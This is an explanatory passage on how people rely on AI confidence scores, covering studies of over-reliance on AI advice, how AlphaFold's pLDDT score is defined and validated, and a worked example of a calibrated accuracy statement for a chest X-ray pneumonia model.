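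Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's confidence changed how likely people thought its predictions were to be right, but did not reliably affect whether they followed them. Stated and observed accuracy did affect whether people followed the predictions. The confidence result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding, possibly because Zhang and colleagues varied the confidence from case to case, which gave each participant a way to tell cases apart, whereas Rechkemmer and Yin compared models with different levels of confidence.

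Experts can misjudge when to rely on an AI tool. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists who often overrode a tool's confident predictions but replaced their own better judgements with its uncertain ones. Following wrong advice can also make diagnoses much less accurate. A press release from RSNA, a society of radiologists, reports that physicians in one study made the right diagnosis 85% to 93% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and 24% to 26% when it was wrong.

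### Reliance on language models

Much the same happens with language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants answered 67% of questions correctly when the AI's answer was right and 25% when it was wrong. They also tended to be less confident and to ask more follow-up questions when the AI was right, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they should accept an answer.

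Access to AI can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could consult it. Across the groups that weren't paid for accuracy, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

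When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The study did not test an AI that is usually right, whose answers would often be sensible to accept. Its result applies to the cases a user most needs to recognise, when the model gives a fluent answer to a question it can't answer correctly.

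Displaying uncertainty beside the text doesn't necessarily solve this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several displays in a large experiment. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them find its errors. Showing a single uncertainty level for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Showing uncertainty about the relations within an answer led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the display instead of checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

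### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units that form the protein's chain. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, so a biologist can rely on one part of a prediction and ignore another. By convention, a score above 90 is very high, 70 to 90 is confident, 50 to 70 is low, and below 50 is very low.

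The score predicts another score, the local distance difference test (lDDT), which measures how well a predicted structure matches an experimental one. AlphaFold's version works as follows for one amino acid.

1. Find its neighbours, the amino acids within 15 ångströms of it in the experimental structure. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.)
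2. Compare the distance to each neighbour in the predicted structure with the distance in the experimental one.
3. Calculate the share of distances that agree to within 0.5 ångströms, then to within 1, 2 and 4.
4. Average the four shares and multiply by 100.

If the shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the score is 82.5. During training, a program calculated this score for structures already known from experiments, and part of the network learned to predict it. A pLDDT of 82.5 therefore estimates how closely the local distances match. It doesn't mean there is an 82.5% chance that the amino acid is in the right place.

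Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, checked the score on 10,795 protein chains from structures newer than the training data. The line that best fitted the results was

actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17.

Chains with a predicted score of 90 had an average actual score of about 88.6, so the predicted scores were nearly right on average. But their correlation with the actual scores was 0.76, so the predicted score for a single chain could be well off.

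In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with 102 maps of electron density, which crystallographers use to work out a structure. Many predictions matched very closely, but about 10% of the amino acids with a pLDDT above 90 were more than 2 ångströms from their experimental positions. That is too far for detailed work such as designing a drug to fit the protein.

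The two checks don't contradict each other. pLDDT covers distances between neighbours, which can all be right within a section of the protein even if the whole section is rotated. A separate score, the predicted aligned error, covers how well AlphaFold has placed sections relative to one another. Proteins also change shape. AlphaFold predicts with high confidence that part of the protein 4E-BP2 is a helix, but according to the European Bioinformatics Institute's guide to AlphaFold, it takes that shape only when bound to a partner. The prediction is therefore wrong for the protein on its own. A biologist who wants to use a pLDDT of 95 needs to know what the score measures and which form of the protein the experiments recorded.

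### A statement to accompany one prediction

Suppose network E, from the section on calibration, looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. For a new patient, its output is "pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.90. In the test, 80% of the 200 outputs with this confidence were right. But the hospital also knows which answer the network gave:

| Output with a confidence of 0.90 | Cases | Right | Share right |
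|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| "No pneumonia" | 120 | 104 | 87% |

The new patient belongs with the 80 cases in the first row. Smaller groups might match the patient better but would contain too few cases, the difficulty discussed in the section on group frequencies. The hospital could give the doctor this statement:

> The network's answer for this X-ray is "pneumonia", with 90% confidence. In testing, it gave this answer with this confidence for 80 patients, and 56 of them (70%) had pneumonia. Because 80 is a small number, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 79%. The test covered 1,000 adults X-rayed in this hospital's emergency department from January to March 2026. Of these, 300 had pneumonia. Two radiologists decided who had pneumonia, using the X-ray and the patient's later records, without seeing the network's answer. The test included no children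 and no X-rays from the portable machine, so it does not show how often the answer is right for them. The 70% stops being valid if the hospital changes the network or the X-ray equipment, or if the share of patients with pneumonia falls below 25% or rises above 35%. It also expires on 31 March 2027 unless a new test confirms it.

The 70% is the figure to use, and the 90% mainly identifies the group of cases from which the 70% was calculated. A doctor can compare the 70% with the threshold for a second reading, which depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort a review takes. If the radiologists had judged the cases from the X-rays alone, the 70% would be the chance that they agreed with the network, not the chance that the patient is ill.

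The hospital can use the base-rate formula in the third section to calculate the limits on the share of patients with pneumonia. If the share were 25%, the 70% probability would become 64%, and if the share were 35%, it would become 75%, so a doctor would probably make the same decision. If only 10% of patients had pneumonia, as might happen in summer, the probability would fall to 38%.

Behzad and colleagues' results give some support to showing the frequency among similar cases, but the researchers did not test a statement this long, and busy doctors may not read it all. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* also describes an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson in which more than 600 people looked for cancer in mammograms, and greater transparency about the computer's advice led to worse decisions. It would be sensible to put the 70%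 and the number of cases next to the output, and the rest of the statement one click away. The hospital could show the statement to a random half of its doctors and compare how often each half accepts wrong outputs and rejects right ones.

The usual alternative is the statement "this model is 90% accurate", which is true of network E. A doctor who applied that figure to the 80 similar outputs would expect 8 errors, but there were 24. The same statement could appear beside an output with a confidence of 0.99, a child's X-ray or a summer patient's X-ray, and the doctor could not tell that the chance of error was different.
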